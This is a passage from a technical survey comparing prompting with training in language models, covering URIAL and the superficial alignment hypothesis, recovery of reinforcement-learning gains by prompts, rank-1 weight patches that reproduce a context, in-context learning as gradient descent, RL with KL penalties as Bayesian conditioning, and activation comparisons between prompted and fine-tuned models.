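where A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two answers, after removing common words and word endings. Two answers with 100 such words each, 50 of them shared, would score 50/150, or 0.33.

With the summaries, the base model scored 0.33 on the open-ended requests and 0.31 on the controversial questions. Different answers by Llama 2 Chat to the same question scored 0.34 and 0.36, respectively, when compared with each other. Lake and colleagues concluded that alignment captures the useful, assistant-like part of what a base model can do and does not extend it. They reasoned that if a prompt can consistently evoke an ability, it is fair to say the model has it.

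However, the summary gives the base model the points to make. In the extreme case, a prompt could contain the whole aligned answer and ask for a copy, which would score a perfect 1 but show only that the model can copy. The comparison also favors the base model because its score is the best of five attempts, while the chat model's is an average over pairs. The results show that the base model can turn an outline into an answer much like the aligned model's, but not that it would have chosen the same outline.

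### Counting the information in a prompt

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to account for such help. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

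The program must contain any prompt, training data or adapter that it needs. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that a base model makes many hard tasks solvable with short programs. URIAL fits in a short program because it uses the same 1,011 tokens for every request. Lake and colleagues' best prompt needs a new summary for each question, and nobody can write that summary until the aligned model has answered, so the summaries don't fit in a short program.

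The results support the hypothesis fairly well under this definition. A 32-billion-parameter base model solved 72.2 percent of a set of grade-school math problems with a program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. Without a program, the base models in the study solved at most 29.6 percent. But prompts were the best method only for the shortest programs, where the gains were modest. Higher scores required training data or adapter weights, and one small model reached its best math score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes.

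After post-training (the alignment and skills training that follows a model's initial training), programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to scores. Post-training had made high scores reachable with very little added information. Some of this effect may come from practice, because the post-training data included the same kinds of problems. The measured lengths are only upper limits, since a shorter program or a better prompt might reach the same scores.

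### Newer models and second questions

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench. In this benchmark, a model answers a request and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both answers out of 10.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, trained | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, trained |
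|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

For the models from the original URIAL study, in the first two rows, the prompt does about as well as training. With the newer Llama 3 and with GPT-4, the trained versions are well ahead, especially on the follow-up. This reverses the earlier pattern, in which stronger base models needed training less.

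URIAL's examples each contain only one exchange, which could explain the poor second answers. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still short of the trained model's 7.73. Adding more single-exchange examples improved first answers, but the benefit leveled off after 10 to 30 examples.

Part of URIAL's success came from the text generation settings rather than the prompt. Lin and colleagues generated text by always taking the most likely token and penalizing repetition. With those settings, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The trained model did well under a much wider range of settings.

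The examples also affect more than the style of the model's responses. Zhao and colleagues took a prompt with six examples and moved each answer down by one, so that every question had the wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, although the prompt contained the same text in a different order.

### Behavior learned through reinforcement learning

Chat manners may be an easy case for recovery with a prompt. Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason, mostly on math and coding problems whose answers a program can verify. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches new abilities or selects ones the model already had.

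*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when k was 1, but the base models caught up and passed them as k grew. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The paper concluded that the training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

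This evidence is about repeated sampling, though, and the researchers deliberately left examples out of the base models' prompts. A model that solves a problem on 2 percent of attempts has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, but someone still has to recognize the right answer. To recover the effect of training, a prompt would have to make the model succeed on its first attempt.

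*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to that. They fixed the first two tokens of the base model's response and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model, the best opening was a period with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". This raised its accuracy on a set of 500 math problems from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the version trained by reinforcement learning. The opening contains no instruction and no hint about the answer. Reinforcement learning had also made such openings more likely, and the base and trained models differed most in their first two tokens. Fu and colleagues similarly found that the effect of a safety prompt was concentrated at the start of an answer.

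On harder problems, an opening recovers less of the gain from training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 problems from AIME, a competition for strong high school students. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its accuracy to 13.2 percent, recovering about a third of the gain.

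The researchers then let the base model write but substituted the trained model's token wherever their first choices differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4 percent, recovering 90 percent of the gain. As in the URIAL comparison, the models agreed almost everywhere, but the answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model still supplied about 250 tokens per answer. A simple rule did not work as a substitute. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at points where the trained model often paused to check its work cut accuracy to 4.5 percent.

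*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reported that a sampling method nearly matched reinforcement learning on several benchmarks without any training. The method favors answers whose full text has high probability under the base model. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on AIME with a limit on answer length, it gave no consistent improvement.

These experiments mostly involve fairly short training on a single kind of task. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a base model could solve all 29 problems that a short training run had fixed, given up to 64 attempts, but that sustained training could modestly improve reasoning. In *KARL* (2026), agents trained to search for information solved more in two attempts than the starting model did in sixteen. Yue and colleagues allowed hundreds of attempts, so the starting model might have caught up with more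 attempts.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer because the result depends on the starting model. The model may already produce complete solutions occasionally, have the component skills but fail to combine them, or lack the skills. A short prompt has the best chance of working in the first case, where the right behavior only needs to become more likely. So far, no published work appears to show a prompt recovering what a model learned through long reinforcement learning or through the several training stages of a commercial model.

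### What the base model had already read

Researchers have distilled prompts into weights and recovered trained behavior with prompts. This is good evidence that prompting and training can produce similar outputs on ordinary requests, though perhaps through different internal mechanisms. The two methods may also differ in robustness. None of the URIAL tests used attacks adapted to the model, and in Maiya and colleagues' experiments, prompted personas were easier to dislodge than trained ones.

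Describing a behavior as "already in the base model" can also be misleading, because the base model may have learned it from other AI systems. Training data now often includes text that AI models wrote, such as conversations with assistants and worked solutions. A base model trained on many such conversations has in effect had some assistant training, and a prompt that brings out the behavior may be recovering the results of that training.

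Wang and colleagues showed that a prompt alone can recover reasoning behavior learned in training. In the later part of Olmo's initial training, 83 percent of the AI-written reasoning examples began with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a sample of that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. Beginning a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2 percent accuracy on math problems, up from 2.4 percent with the unedited data. In a similar experiment, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", and telling the model to "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as telling it to think step by step.

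The cue worked because of what followed it in the training data, and its ordinary meaning hardly mattered. Researchers could test the claim about alignment the same way, by removing assistant conversations from a model's pretraining data, retraining it, and seeing how much assistant behavior URIAL still brings out.

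## Mathematical results on replacing a context with a weight change

Distillation and prompts such as URIAL show that a context and a weight change can produce similar text. Some mathematical results show an exact equivalence. One group of results converts the effect of a context on a transformer into a change to its weights. Another treats prompting and reinforcement learning as the same operation on probabilities. These results are correct, but they are weak evidence for a shared mechanism because they hold so generally.

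### A weight change for one token

A transformer is a stack of blocks, and a standard block has two parts. The attention layer combines information from earlier tokens into a vector (a list of numbers) for the current token. A feedforward network then processes this vector with no further input from other tokens. It first multiplies the vector by a weight matrix W. Within a block, the context can therefore affect the feedforward network only by changing attention's output vector.

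Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, used this fact to replace a context with a change to W. They compared a block's calculation for one token, the query, with and without the context. The formula needs three vectors:

- a is the attention layer's output for the query without the context.
- a_C is its output for the same query with the context.
- δ = a_C − a is the difference the context makes.

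With the context, the feedforward network starts by computing Wa_C, which equals Wa + Wδ. A changed matrix W + ΔW gives the same result without the context if

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ, which means that ΔWa = Wδ

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries, which must not be zero. Multiplying both sides by a confirms the formula, since aᵀa = ‖a‖² and the right-hand side becomes Wδ, as required. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of one column (here Wδ). The change therefore has the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank 1. It does not affect the output of W for any vector perpendicular to a.

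As an example, take a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1):

W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], a = (1, 0), a_C = (1, 1)

Then δ = (0, 1), Wδ = (2, 1) and ‖a‖² = 1, so

ΔW = [[2, 0], [1, 0]]

The new matrix, W + ΔW = [[3, 2], [1, 1]], maps (1, 0) to (3, 1). The old matrix also maps (1, 1) to (3, 1). The rest of the feedforward network therefore receives the same input as it would with the context, and produces the same output.

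Real blocks also have a skip connection, which adds the attention output directly to the block's final output. A second change accounts for this by adding δ to the feedforward network's last bias (a vector of constants added to its result). With both changes in every block, the network gives the same output without the context as with it. Dherin and colleagues confirmed this to within rounding error in a ten-layer transformer.

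The weight change is called implicit because the network never applies it. The network processes the prompt as usual, and the formula describes a different calculation that would give the same result. Finding a_C requires running the model with the prompt, so the formula by itself saves no computation.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every token position and to blocks with layer normalization, which rescales vectors to a standard size. For any two vectors that might enter the feedforward network, the first of them nonzero, the paper's general formula gives a rank-1 weight change that makes the first have the effect of the second. The formula would give a matching weight change even if a_C came from a random number generator. Dherin and colleagues note that their result holds even for the random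 weights a network has before training, when it can't follow any instruction. So the existence of such a change is no evidence that in-context learning resembles training.

### Why one change does not cover every query

Fine-tuning produces a single set of weights for all inputs, whereas ΔW depends on a and δ, which vary from query to query. Sometimes one matrix can serve several queries. Suppose that the context turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1). The query (1, 0) needs the change [[2, 0], [1, 0]], as before, and (0, 1) needs [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. Because the two vectors are perpendicular, neither change disturbs the other, and their sum works for both:

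W + [[2, 1], [1, 0]] = [[3, 3], [1, 1]]

This matrix turns either vector into (3, 1), the correct result.

For a third query, attention gives (1, 1) without the context and (2, 1) with it. The correct result is W(2, 1) = (4, 1), but the new matrix gives (6, 2). No matrix can be correct for all three queries, because any matrix that maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (3, 1) must map their sum, (1, 1), to (6, 2).

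One fixed change to W is exact only if Wδ is a linear function of a across all the queries. There is no reason to expect this with attention, because each earlier token's contribution depends nonlinearly on the query. Dherin and colleagues therefore suggest that no single update can represent a context exactly in a general transformer block. This limit applies to reproducing the context's effect inside each block by changing W. Context distillation has more freedom because it can change many matrices at once and only has to match the final probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee an exact match either.

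### Current architectures

The original proof relied on the feedforward network's final bias, which models such as Llama and Google's Gemma no longer have. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues found other places to make the second change. In a Gemma block, the feedforward output passes through a normalization step and then through a vector m that scales each entry. Adjusting the entries of m can supply the missing δ. In Llama, a rank-1 change to the feedforward network's last matrix supplies it.

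Goldwaser and colleagues reduced the requirements for an exact patch (a weight change that stands in for a context) to two properties. A function is input-controllable if some change to its weights can reproduce the effect of any given change to its input. It is output-controllable if some change to its weights can add any given vector to its output. An exact patch exists whenever the inner part of the feedforward network is input-controllable, the outer part is output-controllable, and the relevant activations are nonzero. This result covers most current designs, including mixture-of-experts models, in which only some of several feedforward networks handle each token. It doesn't hold for a block that ends in normalization with no adjustable scale, because the output then has a fixed length and no weight change can add a large δ to it. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built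 that way.

In a test, a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was prompted to write a weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. The model then generated the forecast again with patches and no prompt. Each new token needed a new set of patches to account for the prompt and everything the model had written so far. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model produced the same token as the prompted model every time. With the less precise 16-bit numbers common in practice, it matched on 87.5 percent of tokens, because adjusting m can involve dividing by values close to zero. A more stable version of the patch raised this to 100 percent. The method also worked on Falcon, another model family, and on a larger Gemma model with an image in its context.

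A perfect score here confirms that the algebra and the code are correct. It doesn't mean that the patched model had learned to write robot forecasts, since the patches for one token generally don't work for the next. Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely many patches would give the same output, and that in theory changing only the final layer would be enough, although this ran into numerical problems. They chose rank-1 patches spread across the layers, partly because these are small and easier to interpret. They also caution that a transformer doesn't necessarily run this algorithm when it reads a prompt just because a context can be compressed into weights.

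### One fixed patch for a whole prompt

To get a reusable weight change, one can give up exactness and look for the matrix M that comes closest over a sample of queries. For queries numbered i, with vectors aᵢ and δᵢ, this means minimizing

Σᵢ ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖²

If the vectors aᵢ span the whole space, there is a unique solution:

M = (Σᵢ (Wδᵢ)aᵢᵀ) (Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

For the three queries above, M is [[4, 1], [2, −1]] divided by 3. The patched matrix gives about (2.33, 0.67) for the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the correct output is (3, 1), and about (4.67, 1.33) for the third query, where the correct output is (4, 1). The compromise is slightly wrong for all three queries, by about 0.67 in the first coordinate and 0.33 in the second.

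Dherin and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer that performs linear regression. With few sample queries, the patch fit those queries but did badly on others. The gap narrowed as they raised the number of sample queries to 100. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They ran the model on each example with and without an instruction and fitted patches one layer at a time, keeping the earlier patches in place.

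The best compromise for the second change, to the bias, is simply the average of the δᵢ. Researchers already use such an average, taken over runs with and without some text, as the direction for activation steering. Mazzawi and colleagues see this as a theoretical justification for steering, and it is one in the sense that the average minimizes the squared error, but that error can still be large.

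| Task | Original model with instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name capitals or countries | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up values in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

(The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, and the others measure accuracy.)

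Ten examples were enough for arithmetic, although the test was small and used the best result from ten training steps. Ten examples were also enough to teach the model to rewrite toxic sentences. The instruction reduced toxicity from 90.5 to 6.7 percent and the patch to 6.2 percent, but the patched model's rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference answers. The result for capitals is more surprising. The patched model lost two-fifths of its accuracy, even though the model could already name most of the capitals and the patch only had to convey what kind of answer to give.

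The dictionary results depended heavily on wording. Mazzawi and colleagues fitted the patches on phrases such as "the value of" followed by a key, then tested them on questions such as what the dictionary stores under that key.

| Entries in the dictionary | Familiar wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

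Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The equations suggest that this happens because many matrices can fit a sample perfectly when it has fewer independent vectors than the dimension of the space, yet differ on other inputs. *PatchKV* (2026), which uses a similar patch to compensate for a shortened store of context, notes that there are infinitely many solutions for a single token, none of which has to generalize beyond that token. Patches therefore have the same coverage problem that distillation had with facts.

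### In-context learning as gradient descent

Older work tries to show a closer link, that reading examples amounts to training on them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. For a single weight matrix and an example with input x, the step is a multiple of the rank-1 matrix exᵀ, where e is the error in the output. Training on many examples adds up many such matrices.

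Attention can take a similar form. For each earlier token i, an attention layer computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and for the current token it computes a query vector q. In linear attention, a simplified version, the earlier tokens contribute

Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀq) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

The context thus acts on q like a sum of rank-1 matrices, as a series of training steps would. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, called this a dual form of gradient descent. They described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning and supported the idea by comparing it with explicit fine-tuning on real tasks.

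A regression problem shows the correspondence between a gradient step and linear attention. Two examples pair the input 1 with the output 2 and the input 2 with the output 4, and the task is to predict the output for 3. If a line starts with slope 0, one gradient step on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, changes the slope to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction is 3. Linear attention gets the same answer without computing a slope. With the inputs as keys and the outputs, multiplied by 0.1, as values, it computes 0.2 × (1 × 3) + 0.4 × (2 × 3) = 3. The correct output is 6, so one step isn't enough, but additional layers can perform more steps.

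*Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the main results of this kind. Akyürek and colleagues showed that transformers trained on linear regression can imitate gradient descent and other classical methods. Von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers trained on such tasks approximate gradient descent and can learn refinements of it. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best solution in their setting is one step of gradient descent with a rescaled gradient, and that stacked attention layers can each perform one step.

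Dherin and colleagues derived a similar result from their weight formula. With linear attention and hand-chosen weights, the implicit weight change equals exactly one gradient step on the squared error over all the examples. This proves that such a network can implement gradient descent, but not that a language model trained on ordinary text has weights like these.

Real transformers mostly use softmax attention, which exponentiates the products kᵢᵀq and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the context's contribution is no longer a fixed matrix times q. According to Dherin and colleagues, other researchers proved in 2024 that even in a linear-attention model, changing the standard attention weights can't exactly reproduce the effect of a context. Those researchers had to add bias terms to make the conversion work.

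For ordinary attention, Dherin and colleagues offer a more general gradient form. Let Wᵢ be the matrix that reproduces the effect of the first i tokens of the context. As the context grows, so does the sequence W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on, and each change in it equals a gradient step on some loss. They acknowledge that this is partly a consequence of algebra, because any sequence of matrices has the same property. If the change from Wᵢ to Wᵢ₊₁ is Gᵢ and the step size is h, one can define the loss

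Lᵢ(W) = −trace(GᵢᵀW) / h

The trace here is the sum of the products of matching entries of Gᵢ and W. The gradient of this loss is −Gᵢ/h, so a step of size h adds exactly Gᵢ. Even an arbitrary change in a single weight, from 3 to 5 to 4, can be written as gradient descent with a step size of 1, first on the loss −2W and then on the loss W. Writing a change as a gradient step is informative only if someone could have specified the loss beforehand, as with the prediction error on the examples.

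Dherin and colleagues say their result is informative because each step measures how much one more token changes the attention output, and because their experiments compare these steps with real fine-tuning on linear regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that the earlier findings apply to language models. Much of the supporting evidence comes from models trained specifically to learn from examples in context, whereas language models acquire this ability as a by-product of predicting text. The hand-built weights also have properties that real models lack. In LLaMA-7B, in-context learning and gradient descent changed the output probabilities differently, and Shen and colleagues consider the equivalence an open hypothesis.

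Even if the hypothesis were true, it would relate prompting only to fine-tuning on the prompt's own examples. Askell and colleagues' counting experiment showed that such fine-tuning can differ from prompting, which is partly why they distilled the prompted model's predictions instead.

### Prompting and reinforcement learning as conditioning

The probabilistic results ignore the inside of the network and compare distributions over text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually gives each text X a reward r(X) and penalizes the model for moving away from its original distribution p. The model's new distribution π should maximize

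J(π) = average of r(X) under π − β KL(π ‖ p)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the best strategy would be to produce only the highest-scoring text, over and over. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe what the penalty does instead. Define a target distribution

p*(X) = p(X) exp(r(X)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As the short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows, the objective then becomes

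J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p*)

The term β log Z is the same for every π, so J is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals p*. The formula for p* has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates beliefs on evidence. The original model p is the prior, and exp(r(X)/β) acts as the evidence.

Putting a prompt C in the context also conditions the model, by replacing p(X) with p(X | C). One can therefore ask which reward would have had the same effect as the prompt. Setting p* equal to p(X | C) and solving for r gives

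r(X) = β log [ p(X | C) / p(X) ]

The reward is positive for texts that the prompt makes more likely and negative for texts it makes less likely. The model in the earlier example refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.2 without its safety prompt and 0.9 with it. If β is 0.1, the matching reward is 0.1 × ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 0.15 for refusing and 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ −0.21 for complying. Training to the optimum multiplies the probability of refusal by 4.5 and the probability of compliance by 0.125, which gives the prompted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

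On-policy distillation with the reverse divergence is reinforcement learning of this kind. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, showed that it follows the same gradient, on average, as training with the log ratio between the prompted model and the student as the reward. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) also considers changing this reward's weight relative to the penalty, which would let a developer strengthen or weaken a prompt's effect. In the refusal example, doubling the weight would raise the refusal rate to 99.7 percent, and halving it would lower the rate to 60 percent.

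This makes precise the suggestion in *The persona selection model* that training, like prompting, is a form of conditioning. Even if a prompt and a reward both update the same prior, the model may not process them in the same way.

### A formula that fits almost any target

The derivation of the matching reward never uses the fact that p(X | C) came from a prompt. For any target distribution q, the reward

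r(X) = β log [ q(X) / p(X) ]

makes q the optimum. The only condition is that p must give some probability to every text that q might produce, and language models normally give every token a probability above zero. Suppose someone trains a model to refuse requests with an even number of letters and obey the rest. The result is also the original model conditioned on a reward, but nobody would infer that the training used the same machinery as a safety prompt.

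*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the DPO method that Maiya and colleagues used for character training, proves that under mild assumptions one can write any reward as β times such a log ratio, up to differences that don't affect preferences between answers to the same request. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* derives the link between distillation and reinforcement learning by adding and subtracting the same term inside the KL divergence, so the link holds for any teacher, with or without a prompt.

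Very different computations can also produce the same target distribution. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. Suppose the target is the original model's distribution with all texts containing swear words removed. A developer could fine-tune the weights toward this target, or leave the weights unchanged and discard any generated text that contains a swear word. Done perfectly, both methods sample from the same distribution, but only fine-tuning changes the network.

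The formula describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach, for example because no setting of the weights can produce the target distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that training only approaches the Bayesian update as it converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. Korbak and colleagues also note that their account doesn't explain why the average reward grows during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model.

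The claim is more informative when the reward comes first, for example from human ratings or a test of correct answers, and someone then finds a prompt that leads to the same optimum. Shenfeld and colleagues make a similar assumption about their method, in which the teacher sees a worked example for each question. They assume the teacher then behaves like the best possible student, one that earns full reward while staying as close as possible to the original model.

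They tested the assumption on a task where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has to choose the right software tool. Accuracy rose from 42 percent to 100 percent when the prompt included an expert answer to the same question. Copying could have produced this score, but the 50 reasoning traces they inspected were all valid and didn't simply repeat the expert answer. The prompted model was also closer to the original than a model fine-tuned on the expert answers, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. Prompting was therefore a smaller change than fine-tuning, but it may not have been the smallest possible.

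*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) identifies a case where the two optima differ. Suppose a model can solve a problem by two correct methods, A and B, and uses A three times as often as B. A reward for correctness multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at three to one. A teacher with a sample solution in its context may raise one probability more than the other. If the samples mostly follow A, the student can end up using A far more than three times as often as B. Both kinds of training fit the conditioning formula, but with different rewards.

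### Targets that no prompt can reach

Some rewards have no matching prompt, although every prompt has a matching reward. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, demonstrated this with small networks that predict coin flips. They trained the networks on sequences from coins whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The ideal predictor for these sequences follows the exact form of Laplace's sunrise rule, which says that after h heads in n flips, the next flip has a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of being heads. In this setting, a prompt is a series of flips placed before the real ones.

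Such a prompt can prepare the ideal predictor for a single coin, because a long run of flips with 20 percent heads leaves little doubt that the coin lands heads 20 percent of the time. Genewein and colleagues then set a different target, in which each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, one with a 20 percent chance of heads and the other with an 80 percent chance. The ideal prediction for this target is 0.68 after one head and 0.80 after ten heads in a row. Without a prompt, Laplace's rule gives 0.67 and 0.92, which is too high after ten heads. After a prompt of three heads and three tails, it gives 0.56 and 0.78, so it reacts too little to the first flip.

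Longer prompts don't solve the problem, because any series of flips leaves the ideal predictor with beliefs that have a single peak, and matching the target requires two, at 20 and 80 percent. Genewein and colleagues also tried soft prompts, which are sequences of optimized vectors that need not match real tokens. These improved predictions but still fell short, even with 25 vectors instead of 6. Full fine-tuning reached the ideal predictions, as did a LoRA adapter on the transformer.

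A language model's training data may include descriptions of two-coin problems, so a sentence explaining the setup might work where a series of flips cannot. The limit applies to targets that no combination of prior beliefs and prompt can express. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to identify those tasks for the largest models, because nobody can write down the distribution such a model learned in training.

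## Comparing activations and weights

A formula that can turn any context into a weight change says little about what a trained network does with either. To find out, researchers run a prompted model and a trained model on the same inputs and compare their activations. Many of these comparisons use the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity:

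cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

Cosine similarity depends heavily on which vectors are compared. Suppose a model's activation for some question is (10, 0, 0), a prompt changes it to (10, 1, 0), and fine-tuning changes it to (10, 0, 1). The two resulting activations have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99. But the changes are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

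*Personality Vector* (2025) compares whole activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a personality questionnaire with a personality described in its prompt, and fine-tuned copies answered the same questions. Their activations had a cosine similarity above 0.90 across the layers, which the paper takes as a sign that prompting and fine-tuning bring out the same traits. But all the models started from the same weights and read the same questions, so their activations could have been this similar even if the prompt and the training had changed them in unrelated ways.

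### The same examples in the context and in the weights

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) asked whether a model with solved examples in its context works like a model fine-tuned on the same examples. They used Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and recorded the output of every attention layer at the answer tokens. The outputs of the prompted and fine-tuned models were most similar near the first and last layers and least similar in the middle. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the outer layers handle tokens individually, while the middle layers process the set of examples as a whole.

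They then trained models to close the gap. For each training question, the model wrote an answer with the other examples in its context, and the researchers stored its activations. Next, they gave the model the same question and answer without the examples, and trained a LoRA adapter to minimize the squared difference between the new activations and the stored ones. After that, they did ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base with four examples per task.

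| Task | Examples in context | Fine-tuned | Activations matched | Matched, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of movie reviews (SST2) | 85.4% | 65.2% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| Tone of financial news | 63.6% | 67.4% | 63.1% | 78.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 87.7% | 88.3% | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| True-or-false reasoning | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Grade-school math | 76.4% | 70.9% | 77.4% | 73.6% |

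Matching activations first also improved calibration, which is how well a model's confidence agrees with its accuracy. On SST2, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.13 with examples in context, 0.22 after fine-tuning alone and 0.06 after matching followed by fine-tuning. Across experiments with more than 13,000 trained models, calibration improved as activations came closer to those of the prompted model. Accuracy did not always peak at the closest match, because the prompted model is sometimes wrong.

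The fine-tuned models in this comparison, though, learned from correct labels, not from the prompted model's outputs. A model can learn very little from four labels about how the prompted model would respond to other questions. The divergence in the middle layers is therefore evidence that prompting differs from ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples. Context distillation trains the student to match the prompted model's outputs, usually on many more inputs, so the divergence might be smaller.

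Mishra and colleagues came closer to distillation when they trained on answers the prompted model had written. In this experiment, accuracy on grade-school math was 66.4 percent with fine-tuning alone and 77.0 percent with training on both the answers and the activations. Accuracy with fine-tuning alone had a standard deviation of 18 points between runs, and the fine-tuned students learned from sampled words rather than the teacher's probabilities. The improvement still suggests that the teacher's activations contain useful information that a handful of its answers leaves out.

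The researchers also compared the adapters' weights. If U₁ and U₂ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspaces that two rank-r adapters use, the overlap is

‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / r

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Models with matched activations kept about 39 percent of their subspace after further fine-tuning, whereas models with fine-tuning alone had almost no overlap with them. This is weaker evidence of different computations than it may seem. Two unrelated rank-8 subspaces in a space with thousands of dimensions hardly overlap, and infinitely many weight changes can have the same effect on a given input. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two adapters that learned the same task by the same method from different random starting points.

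Systems that convert a context directly into an adapter have a similar problem. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SADA* that, in existing systems, the activations of the model with the adapter diverge sharply in the deeper layers from those of the model with the full context. They attribute this partly to the training signal and partly to which activations the system reads when it builds the adapter. Their own system trains the adapter to reproduce the prompted model's internal states as well as its outputs. It outperformed earlier systems on long texts, language understanding and summarization, and performed about as well as in-context learning. The divergence in existing systems shows that training on outputs had not forced the internal states to match.

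### Language models that edit another model's weights

Examples of a simple task, such as naming antonyms, shift a model's activation at the last token of the prompt by nearly the same vector whatever the question is. Researchers call this shift a task vector because adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples reproduces much of the examples' effect.

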